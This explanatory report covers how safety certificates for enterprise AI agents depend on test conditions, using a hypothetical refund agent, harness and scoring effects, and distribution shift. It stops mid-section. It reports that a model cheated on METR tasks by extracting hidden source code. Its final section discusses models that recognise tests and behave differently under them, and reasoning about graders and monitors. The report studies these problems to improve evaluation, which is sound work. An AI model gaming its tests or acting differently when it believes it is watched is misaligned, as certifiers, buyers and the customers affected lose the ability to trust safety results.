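# Certifying AI systems for enterprise use: how test conditions differ from real workloads, and how to limit a safety claim to what was tested

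## What a safety certificate claims

A safety certificate for an AI system is a declaration, by an organisation independent of both the vendor and the buyer, that the system meets a set of written requirements. Buyers, their regulators and their customers may rely on the declaration because they cannot examine the system closely themselves. The certifier bases it largely on tests, each run under particular conditions, with certain requests, a certain store of data, one version of the software and one set of permissions. The buyer then runs the system under its own conditions, which can differ slightly or greatly from those of the tests. Whether the certificate still supports any conclusion about the system under the buyer's conditions depends first on what it claims.

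### Agents and the software around them

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text it receives. A chatbot sends the reply to a person, while an agent can also use tools, for example to look up an order or pay out money. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the software around the model, which engineers call the harness, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. The model then produces the next step, and this repeats until the task ends.

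An agent is riskier than a chatbot because it can use tools. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, notes that calls to other programs, file writes and code commits can change the state of the world. As examples of how common agents have become, it cites the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 employees are building them on its internal platform, and the payments company Stripe, which merges more than 1,300 agent-written, human-reviewed code changes per week.

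Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and may refund up to $200 without asking anyone. The agent's *configuration* is everything that makes up the running system: the model version, the instructions, the tools and permissions, the data sources, any memory kept between conversations, the safeguards and the points at which a person must approve something. Where the retailer sets the $200 limit matters, because a refund tool that rejects larger amounts enforces the limit whatever the model produces, while a limit that appears only in the instructions holds only as long as the model follows them.

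An assessment should therefore cover the agent as configured. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only read data in a sealed test environment. If the same product is given credentials for the live systems, they argue, it poses a different risk. In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response proposes separate definitions for an *AI agent*, the component that pursues a goal and selects actions, and an *agentic system*, the whole arrangement through which the agent works, including people. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether the configured system is under proper control.

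### Evaluation, audit, assurance and certification

People use these four words loosely, and a buyer who takes one for another can end up trusting the wrong thing.

In an *evaluation*, someone gives the system tasks and measures what it does. For the refund agent, they send thousands of made-up customer messages and count the refunds it should not have issued. In an *audit*, an examiner checks records, settings and procedures against requirements. Here the examiner would check whether the refund tool has a limit, who can change that limit, and whether the retailer logs every call to the tool. AIUC describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The evidence comes partly from the configuration and logs and partly from a test that tries to push the agent into unauthorised actions.

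*Assurance* is wider than either. *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international vocabulary standard from ISO/IEC/IEEE, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Test results, audit findings, inspections and simulations all count as evidence towards assurance, but they provide it only when an argument connects them to the claim.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard that sets the general terms for testing and certifying anything from a product to a person, classifies assessments by who performs them. A first party provides the thing being assessed, a second party has an interest in using it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary page of the European data-infrastructure project, repeats the standard's definition of certification as third-party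 attestation. Gaia-X's *Attestation* defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. A note to the definition adds that the statement does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee.

What a certificate claims therefore depends on the specified requirements. If the only requirements are that the refund tool has a limit and the retailer keeps logs, a certifier can truthfully certify an agent that gives $150 refunds to people who never bought anything. AIUC makes a similar distinction. It says that certification ordinarily indicates conformity with criteria, while assurance for a particular deployment concerns whether its controls are well designed and work, and that neither should imply a guarantee of safety. AIUC discloses that it has a commercial interest, since it owns AIUC-1, a certification standard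 for agents. Under that standard, accredited outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. A certifier has little to gain from telling regulators how limited certificates are, so the admission deserves some weight.

### The four parts of a claim

A certificate makes at least one *claim*, explicitly or implicitly. A claim states that a named system has a named property under stated conditions, with a stated degree of confidence. These four parts follow from the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, in which a claim is a true-or-false statement that limits both the value of an unambiguously defined property and the uncertainty about whether the value stays within those limits. The claim applies for some duration and under stated conditions.

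For the refund agent the parts might look like this:

- **System:** this model version, with these instructions, this refund tool and these permissions.
- **Property:** the agent issues no more than a stated number of unauthorised refunds per thousand requests, where "unauthorised" means that the retailer's refund policy did not allow the payment.
- **Conditions:** messages in English, from the retailer's own customers, about orders in its database, for the next six months.
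- **Confidence:** how sure the evidence entitles anyone to be that the property holds, for instance 95%.

By comparison, the sentence "this agent is safe" gives no conditions or level of confidence, and its other two parts are vague. "Safe" might refer to the retailer's money, customers' personal data or the tone of the replies, and "this agent" could mean more than one configuration once the vendor replaces the model. Nobody could say what observation would prove the sentence wrong.

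Hsu and colleagues start from a similar question, "Is this agent reliable?", and replace it with a claim that tests can contradict. Where D stands for one deployed system, they write the scope of the claim as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, meaning how much the agent does without a person. O is the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for a structured description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action the agent may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. The certificate's claim about the domain fails if the agent continues after a request takes it outside that domain. The claim about actions fails if the agent's permissions allow a kind of action that is not in A⁺, and the claim about controls fails if a documented control is missing from the running system.

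One of Hsu and colleagues' two worked examples is a coding agent inside a bank. The agent may read code, run tests, draft changes and propose merging them. It may not merge or deploy anything, or touch access controls, and a person approves every merge. The safety claim lasts one month or until a material change to the model, tools or controls, whichever comes first. Use on customer-facing systems needs a separate assessment. Hsu and colleagues note that the out-of-scope statement is longer than the claim itself, which seems about right for a claim meant to be relied on.

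Their scheme is weakest on the fourth part. In both worked examples, each claim carries one of three confidence levels rather than a number. The levels record whether the institution merely asserts the claim, has tested it in-house or has had an independent assessor test it. This is useful for knowing who produced the evidence, but not how much evidence there is, and Hsu and colleagues list how many times an evaluator should repeat a test among their unanswered research questions. The draft is also a proposal, and the work of compiling such claims for real deployments is still to come.

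*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the users, environments and circumstances of a deployment must be specified before the evaluation, as part of the safety claim, because they determine which population the claim is about. These conditions are the part of a claim that vendors and buyers most easily treat as minor details. Safety engineers have long specified them. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes an established engineering standard that defines an assurance case in terms of a system operating as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning agent deployments, asks for more detail: a requirement should state the claim, test method, pass criterion, population, workload, version and treatment of uncertainty.

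### The refund agent in figures

The *workload* in that list means the requests, data and situations that a system encounters in actual use, and how often each occurs. Before certification, an evaluator tested the hypothetical refund agent on 5,000 scenarios, all in English. The retailer expects 100,000 requests a month. The table compares the tests with the workload, counting each request under only one heading.

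| Kind of request | Test scenarios | Unauthorised refunds in the tests | Share of the workload | Requests a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine queries | 4,000 | 4 | 60% | 60,000 |
| Disputed refunds | 800 | 8 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Messages with attached documents | 200 | 10 | 15% | 15,000 |
| Messages in other languages | 0 | no tests | 5% | 5,000 |
| **Total** | **5,000** | **22** | **100%** | **100,000** |

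The evaluator also looked for disclosures of another customer's data and found none in the 5,000 scenarios.

### Declared, tested and actual regions

An *operating region* is the set of conditions in which a system is used, and a certificate involves three versions of it. The *declared region* is what the rules permit. The *tested region* is what the evaluator tried. The *actual region* is what occurs once the system is running.

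Most published definitions concern the declared region. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) calls it the operational envelope, "the formally specified space within which an agent is certified to operate", and builds it from elements including the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the properties that must always hold and the regulations that bind it. AIUC's version, the operating envelope, covers authorised users, data, tools, actions, limits and approvals, among other things. Such a description is easy to write, but writing it does not ensure that the tests cover the whole region or that the system stays inside it.

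Messages to the refund agent in other languages are *permitted but untested*. The retailer lets customers write in any language, and 5,000 a month write in these other languages, but the evaluator sent no such messages. The agent may handle them well, but there is no test result to show whether it does. A certificate that covers "customer messages" without qualification would still include them.

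A region can also be *tested but never used*. Suppose 500 of the routine scenarios had been about gift cards, which this retailer does not sell. They would make the test look larger without adding direct evidence about the requests its customers send. This is the least dangerous of the mismatches, and the results could become useful if the retailer started selling gift cards. But a buyer who reads "5,000 scenarios" on a certificate cannot tell how many are relevant to its business.

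*Used but not permitted* is more serious, because the rules don't cover it and the tests usually don't either. It can happen openly, as when the retailer's staff start using the refund agent to settle suppliers' invoices. Hsu and colleagues hold that a claim no longer holds as soon as the agent operates outside any element of its scope. They also want the agent to recognise a request from outside its domain and then halt, refuse or pass it to a person. A market-research agent, for example, would turn down an instruction about margin calls. An evaluator can test for this by deliberately sending forbidden requests. The tested region then extends beyond the declared one, but outside the declared region the evaluator measures only whether the agent declines.

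Perhaps more often, a system leaves its declared region without anyone deciding that it should. A policy may describe an agent's access as read-only while its credentials allow it to write. Or the rules may require a person to approve every important action, but the person clicks "approve" every time without reading. Hsu and colleagues would reclassify such a system at the higher tier of autonomy at which it effectively runs, whatever its settings. They look for evidence in approval logs, which show how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject the agent's proposals. Even if the incoming messages look exactly like those in the tests, a safeguard has changed, and safeguards are as much a part of the claim's conditions as the messages are.

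### What can occur and how often

A region records only whether something can occur. An *operational profile* also records how often, by listing the kinds of use and the share of the workload that each makes up. The column of percentages in the table is the retailer's profile. A second retailer might receive the same four kinds of request and permit the same refunds, but sell electrical goods, so that most of its customers attach a photograph or a receipt. The two retailers would have the same region but very different profiles, so the same agent, behaving in the same way, could produce a very different number of unauthorised refunds for each.

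Lin and colleagues describe this as a problem of exposure. A count of failures depends on both how a system behaves and how many opportunities it has had to fail, so the count alone cannot rank one system against another. Their evidence comes from automated driving. Companies testing automated vehicles in California historically had to report disengagements, which occur when the automated system gives up control or a human driver takes it back. The companies chose different routes, vehicles and testing strategies, so a low rate could come from a good system or from easy roads. A later study of Waymo's driverless cars calculated crash rates over 7.14 million miles driven with only passengers aboard and compared them with benchmarks for human drivers. This accounts for exposure, but Lin and colleagues note that the comparison is still only as good as the match in geography, operating conditions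 and the domain in which the cars drive.

A set of tests also has a profile, whether or not anyone chose it. In the evaluation of the refund agent, 80% of the scenarios were routine queries, 16% were disputed refunds and 4% had documents attached. In the retailer's workload, the shares are 60%, 20% and 15%. Ten of the 22 unauthorised refunds came from the 200 scenarios with documents, the most under-represented kind tested, so the overall failure rate in the tests is not the rate the retailer should expect from its workload.

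## How test conditions differ from enterprise workloads

Even if the evaluator's 5,000 scenarios had matched the retailer's mix exactly, the failure rate in the tests could still have differed from the rate in use. The live agent might run a newer model, read order records full of duplicates or deal with customers who argue. The retailer might disagree with the evaluator about which refunds were mistakes. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) defines *external validity* as whether evidence extends to the populations, circumstances, time periods and workflows of actual use. Researchers have measured gaps between tests and use in the requests, the configuration, the setting and the scoring.

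### Different requests

Let x be a request and everything the agent can see when it answers, such as the message and the order record. Let y be the right answer, here whether the retailer's policy allows the refund. P denotes probabilities in the tests, and Q denotes probabilities in use. P(x) is how often x appears in the tests, and P(y∣x) is the probability that y is the right answer to x. A *distribution shift* is a difference between P and Q, and the table defines the four kinds that matter most here.

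| Kind | In notation | In words | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y∣x) = Q(y∣x) | The mix of requests changes, but each request keeps its right answer | More customers attach documents |
| Label shift | P(y) ≠ Q(y), while P(x∣y) = Q(x∣y) | The right answers occur in different proportions, but the requests behind each answer look the same | More customers claim refunds they are not owed, in the usual words |
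| Concept shift | P(y∣x) ≠ Q(y∣x) for some x | The same request now has a different right answer | The retailer shortens its return window |
| Support mismatch | Q(x) > 0 for some x where P(x) = 0 | Some requests occur in use that had no chance of occurring in the tests | Customers write in other languages |

Covariate shift changes the overall result whenever a system does better on some kinds of request than on others. *FDE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on configuring the environments in which software runs. Each of the seven models attempted 66 "greenfield" tasks, which start from nothing, and 70 repair tasks. On average, the models solved 51.3% of the greenfield tasks and 82.0% of the repairs, so the overall score applies to a buyer whose work is split about evenly between the two.

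The mix of tasks can decide which model looks better. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 51.5% of the greenfield tasks and 74.3% of the repairs, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 42.4% and 88.6%. At those rates, Luna would lead by 54% to 47% on a workload of 90% greenfield tasks and 10% repairs, and DeepSeek would lead by 84% to 72% if the proportions were reversed. An evaluator who knows the buyer's mix can correct for this, as long as the tests cover every kind of task in it.

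An agent's success rate can also depend on who writes the requests. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people to play customers in 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test for customer-service agents. The same GPT-4o agent completed 50.6% of tasks for American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not significant. An evaluator whose testers all write alike could therefore report a success rate that does not hold for many of the retailer's customers.

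An older medical case shows label shift. Epic, an American vendor of hospital record systems, supplied a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. At the alert threshold examined in the study, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis.

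That 12% depends on how common sepsis is. About 7% of stays in Michigan involved sepsis. If the share were twice as high and the model were just as good at telling patients with sepsis from those without it, about 23% of alerts would be right. The AUC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is, because it compares patients who have sepsis with patients who don't, so label shift alone can't explain the fall to 0.63.

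The gap may have arisen because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently, so that the same patient record could have different right answers. It may also have arisen because Michigan's patients and record-keeping differed from those on which Epic had built the model. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In October 2022 the health-news outlet STAT reported, from company documents, that Epic had overhauled the model, adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before use. These changes fit both explanations, but nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the gap each one caused.

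Whether a new policy causes concept shift for the refund agent depends on what the agent can see. Suppose the retailer cuts its return window from 60 days to 30. If the window appears only in the agent's instructions and nobody updates them, the same message about the same 45-day-old order now has a different right answer. The agent still approves the refund, which is now unauthorised. Rerunning the old tests would not reveal the problem, because their answer key is still based on the 60-day window. If the agent instead looks up the current policy every time, the policy text is part of x, so the new rule changes what the agent reads. It may still fail to apply the rule correctly.

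Support mismatch is the hardest of the four to notice from test results, because the missing cases produce no results. The *support* of a test is the set of situations that could occur in it. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) compared five earlier tests of workplace agents and found that none checked whether an agent keeps confidential information to itself. It then tested agents on requests for other customers' personal data, internal figures and unpublished company knowledge, with 240 such queries for each of two simulated businesses. Under standard instructions, the nine models refused between 0% and 2.9% of the queries in the customer-facing tasks of the business that sold to other companies.

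These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But an agent could have done well on all five earlier tests while giving out phone numbers to anyone who asked. Similarly, the refund agent's record of no improper disclosures would mean very little if no scenario had included a request for another customer's data.

### Different configurations

Even on identical requests, an agent can do much better or worse when its configuration changes. A clear example comes from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. ARC Prize reported two scores for OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same games: 62.7% and 99.9%.

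The two headline runs used different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. With reasoning effort at its maximum in both harnesses, the model scored 62.7% with Standard and 98.6% with Provider Adapter, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap between the headline runs.

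Lowering the reasoning effort had very different effects in the two harnesses. At the "low" setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter. The effect of one part of a configuration can depend on another, so a certifier can't test each part separately and add up the results.

OpenAI had already complained about the official Standard harness. Its July paper, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed conversations, two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an effect in the same direction. ARC Prize keeps both harnesses, the Standard one to compare models from different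 companies under equal conditions and the other to measure how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it.

People easily confuse results from different harnesses. After Astra's launch, many compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both models, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large but is a different claim.

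Tasks closer to an enterprise's own work show the same effect on a smaller scale. *AlphaEval* (2026) consists of 94 tasks built from companies' actual requirements. Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 when it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 53.45 inside Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. From tests on workplace tasks in *EnterpriseClawBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that evaluators should report each combination of harness and model.

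A safeguard can make a model less useful for ordinary work. Huang and colleagues added an instruction to decline requests for sensitive information. In single-message tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals of such requests rose from 0.4% to 24.2%, while its success at two ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. A vendor could truthfully advertise 38.8% for usefulness and 24.2% for confidentiality, even though no single configuration achieved both. With the same instruction, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from zero to 62.9% and its task success did not fall, so a safeguard's effect on usefulness in one model is a poor guide to its effect in another.

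The configuration can also change after the test if the vendor replaces the model. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems. They found that teams adapt instructions and harnesses to one model's behavior, so a newer model can break a working agent. One team kept old models running alongside the new ones for this reason.

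An agent's permissions can also change. Another team lets its agent only read the live systems and write bug reports for engineers, so testing it doesn't show what its mistakes would do if it could modify those systems.

### Different settings

The setting is what surrounds a single request, including the length of the conversation, the state of the records, the people involved and the agent's earlier actions. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of conversation length by running business tasks in two ways. The agent either received the whole request at once or had to ask a simulated customer for the details, which the customer released bit by bit. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 58.3% with the whole request to 30.0% with the gradual one in a business that sold to consumers, and from 54.1% to 35.1% in a business that sold to other companies. In nine of the 20 failures the researchers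 examined, the agent had never obtained all the information it needed.

Newer systems may handle long tasks much better. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks that run over several messages and change records as they go, and the systems fully completed between 64.32% and 83.60% of them. These tasks differ from Huang and colleagues', so the results are not directly comparable, but a buyer should not assume that the 2025 drop still applies.

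There is less evidence on messy records. Huang and colleagues filled their simulated businesses with generated data. About two-thirds of the professionals they asked rated the data realistic or highly realistic for the business that sells to companies, and slightly fewer said so of the other business. Zhong and colleagues instead built 852 tasks from actual workplace sessions, with the mixed files people had used in them. On 120 manually checked tasks, the best combination of harness and model scored 0.663. This shows that the work is difficult, but the messy files are only one possible reason, because the researchers did not run the same tasks with tidy files.

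Tests of customer-service agents often use a second language model to play the customer, because hiring thousands of people is slow and expensive. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators were too cooperative. They volunteered complete information early, showed little real uncertainty and changed course without complaint when the agent made a mistake, where people would object. The researchers conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" that raises agents' success rates above those with people.

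Seshadri and colleagues also found that an agent's success rate depends on which model simulates the customer. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Their comparison with real people shows how an average can hide errors. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent never completed in five simulated runs to tasks it always completed, so the simulated success rate was 50%. The rate with American participants was 45.2%, which looks like a small gap.

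On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, the rate with people was only 39.0%. Part of the first difference is probably due to selection, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row may well succeed on a sixth attempt. The second difference is harder to dismiss as an artefact. A simulated test that looked nearly right overall would have badly misled a retailer whose requests were mostly of moderate difficulty.

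Human reviewers are often missing from tests too. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% of systems rely mainly on people to check the results. These percentages are rough because the sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts and the survey dates from 2025. If most deployed agents work this way, a test of the agent alone measures only part of the system the buyer runs. Such a test can understate the system's reliability, because a careful reviewer would catch some of the errors, or overstate it if the vendor counts on a reviewer who in practice approves everything.

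Finally, an agent in use has to deal with the results of its own earlier actions and with what several people have told it. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of long business tasks, starts each run from a fresh copy of the same database. This makes runs comparable, but no run has to deal with mistakes made in an earlier one.

The refund agent would have no such protection. Suppose one member of a household wrongly tells it that a parcel never arrived, and the agent writes "non-delivery confirmed" in the order record. When another member asks for a refund a week later, the agent treats its own note as fact. Each step might look fine when tested separately, so an evaluator would have to run conversations one after another on the same records to find the failure.

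### Different ideas of success

A test's rule for what counts as success can be more lenient than the buyer's. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured this difference for programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and an automated grader decides whether an AI system's change to the code solves each problem. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes from three of the projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

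The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. To measure that inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score. Without that adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. METR also checked whether the grader had rejected valid changes, and found that it had done so in only one of 27 problems.

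The study covers models only up to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The AI systems had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would revise the work after a review. METR says the gap doesn't show a basic limit on what the models can do. A certificate based on the automated grader would still have overstated to a buyer how many changes the projects would accept as written.

A few months later the scoring rule affected METR's own results far more. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

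| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The confidence interval for the standard method runs from 5 to 40 hours. It does not account for the choice of scoring rule, and both alternative estimates lie well outside it. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It also noticed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, which raises the separate problem of systems that recognise a test.

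In customer service, the equivalent of cheating is reaching the right outcome by breaking the rules. The refund agent might pay a customer who is owed the money but skip the identity check. An evaluator who looks only at the final payment would count this as a success. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, scores the same test conversations twice. An automatic check covers outcomes, required steps and prohibited actions, and an inspection then assesses each decision along the way, so a conversation can reach the right outcome and still fail the inspection.

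Once an agent is live, *CARE* relies mainly on customer satisfaction, which is a different measure again. Zhou and colleagues found that the automatic success score in τ-bench, which checks the final state of the database, was largely unrelated to how people rated the interaction. This doesn't make customer ratings the better measure for a safety claim, because a customer who receives an unauthorised refund will probably be happy with it. The scoring rule has to measure the property named in the claim, which for the refund agent is whether the retailer's policy allowed the payment.

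### When tests and use agree

Despite these gaps, some researchers have found that tests predict live results fairly well. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes agents at Nubank, a company with more than 100 million users. For an agent that handles questions about card delivery, it reports a strong correlation between results in simulation and results with customers. In a large live experiment, the new version raised a customer-recommendation score by 37 points and the share of customers who needed no human help by 29 percentage points over earlier versions. The researchers have a stake in the method, but they checked it against real customers.

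*A/B Agent* (2026) gives more precise figures for a different task, which is proposing changes to an online service for the company to test on its users. A language model scored the proposals in advance, and the researchers compared its scores with the results of live experiments. The correlation was 0.742 for the correctness score and 0.668 for the overall score, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

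Zhou and colleagues' data also suggest that a test can be unrealistic in a way that hardly affects the result. When GPT-4o played the customer, its style scored 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's, compared with 87.4 between groups of people. Yet once the researchers had grouped the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from its rates with people by 9.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.1 points between one group of people and another.

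A correlation between test and live results shows only that better test results tend to go with better live results. If every live failure rate were exactly three times the test rate, the correlation would be perfect even though every test understated the live rate. A vendor choosing between two versions of an agent mainly needs to know which one performs better. But a certificate stating that the agent issues no more than a certain number of unauthorised refunds per thousand requests must be based on the live rate itself, which a correlation does not provide.

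Checks after launch can measure how accurate a particular system is in use. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) compared 1,508 live sessions with a new customer-service agent and 1,508 with the older system. Reviewers judged 89.52% of the new agent's sessions accurate, against 79.00% for the older system. The researchers treat this difference as descriptive rather than causal because the sessions came through separate entry points and customers were not assigned at random. The new agent may have received easier questions.

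The measurements above suggest that the gap between test conditions and real workloads varies too much for a buyer to subtract a typical figure from every test score. A change of harness moved Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort and Opus 4.6's by 11. Longer conversations lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 28 points in one simulated business and 19 in the other, while GPT-4o mini lost only two points in the second.

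A little algebra shows why. Let f(x) be the chance that the agent fails on request x in the tests, and g(x) the chance that it fails on the same request in use. The failure rate in use minus the failure rate in the tests is then

Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] f(x) + Σ Q(x) [g(x) − f(x)]

where each sum runs over all possible requests. The first sum is the effect of the changed mix. The second is the effect of anything that makes the same request go better or worse in use, such as a new harness, a longer conversation, a changed policy or a stricter idea of success. The two sums can add up or cancel out, which is why a small overall gap does not prove that the test was realistic.

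Every term depends on the particular agent and workload. A gap measured for programming agents reflects their failure rates and mix of tasks, neither of which applies to refunds. The existing tests also cannot fully measure the refund agent's own gap, because f(x) has not been measured for messages in other languages.

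## When a system behaves differently because it is being tested

An evaluator could narrow most of those gaps by copying the buyer's requests, configuration and records more closely. But the test itself can also change how the system behaves. More tests of the same kind cannot reveal this, because each one changes the behaviour in the same way.

In the refund agent's tests, 8 of the 800 disputed refunds ended in an unauthorised payment, a rate of 1%. Suppose the agent makes this mistake three times as often when nothing about a conversation suggests a test. The retailer handles 20,000 disputed refunds a month, so it would make about 600 unauthorised payments a month instead of the expected 200. Testing another 80,000 scenarios would still give a rate of about 1%, and the smaller margin of error would make people more confident in a figure that is too low for real conversations.

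A test can mislead in this way for three reasons. The system may detect the test and behave differently during it. The developer may have tuned the product to a test it knew in advance. Or the model's training data may have included the test's questions and answers, so that the model repeats answers it could not have worked out.

### The Volkswagen diesel case

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a clear example of a system that detected when it was being tested. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the company a notice of violation of the Clean Air Act. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen had installed software on certain diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the legal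 standard. Yacobucci (2015), in a note for the US Congress, put emissions at 10 to 40 times the standard and the number of cars at nearly half a million.

Volkswagen's software could recognise the emissions test because the test always followed the same procedure. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers at prescribed speeds, and nobody needs to steer it. The violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* lists steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time and barometric pressure among the software's inputs, and states that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

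Measurements on the road exposed the software. Repeating the laboratory test would not have done so, because a car with the software could produce the same results as a car that was clean everywhere. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable equipment to measure the exhaust of diesel cars as they drove. They found emissions as much as 35 times the standard. John German of the Council had expected relatively clean cars, because American limits were stricter than European ones, and had hoped the results would help to improve diesels in Europe.

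DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts that these results raised the questions that led the EPA and California's air regulator to the software. The excess appeared both in older cars and in newer ones with a different exhaust treatment, so a single faulty component was an unlikely explanation. The researchers were not looking for cheating, and they found that the laboratory figures were wrong for road driving without needing to know how the software worked.

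Unlike Volkswagen's software, which contained a rule that somebody had written, a language model can come to treat tests differently without anyone writing such a rule or wanting the result. Nobody can find the difference by reading the model's code.

### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, whether or not it then behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) separates this ability from a model's propensity to consider whether it is in a test and act on the answer. A certifier mostly cares about how far behaviour stays the same whatever the model believes about being tested, which cheema's post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), calls *evaluation invariance*. A model that always recognises tests but behaves the same way in them as in real use would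 still give usable results.

The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest. The researchers treat such scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has yet checked.

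A second method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used both methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They also counted *metagaming*, reasoning about how graders or monitors will judge the work. "Alignment" in the table means behaving as the developer intends.

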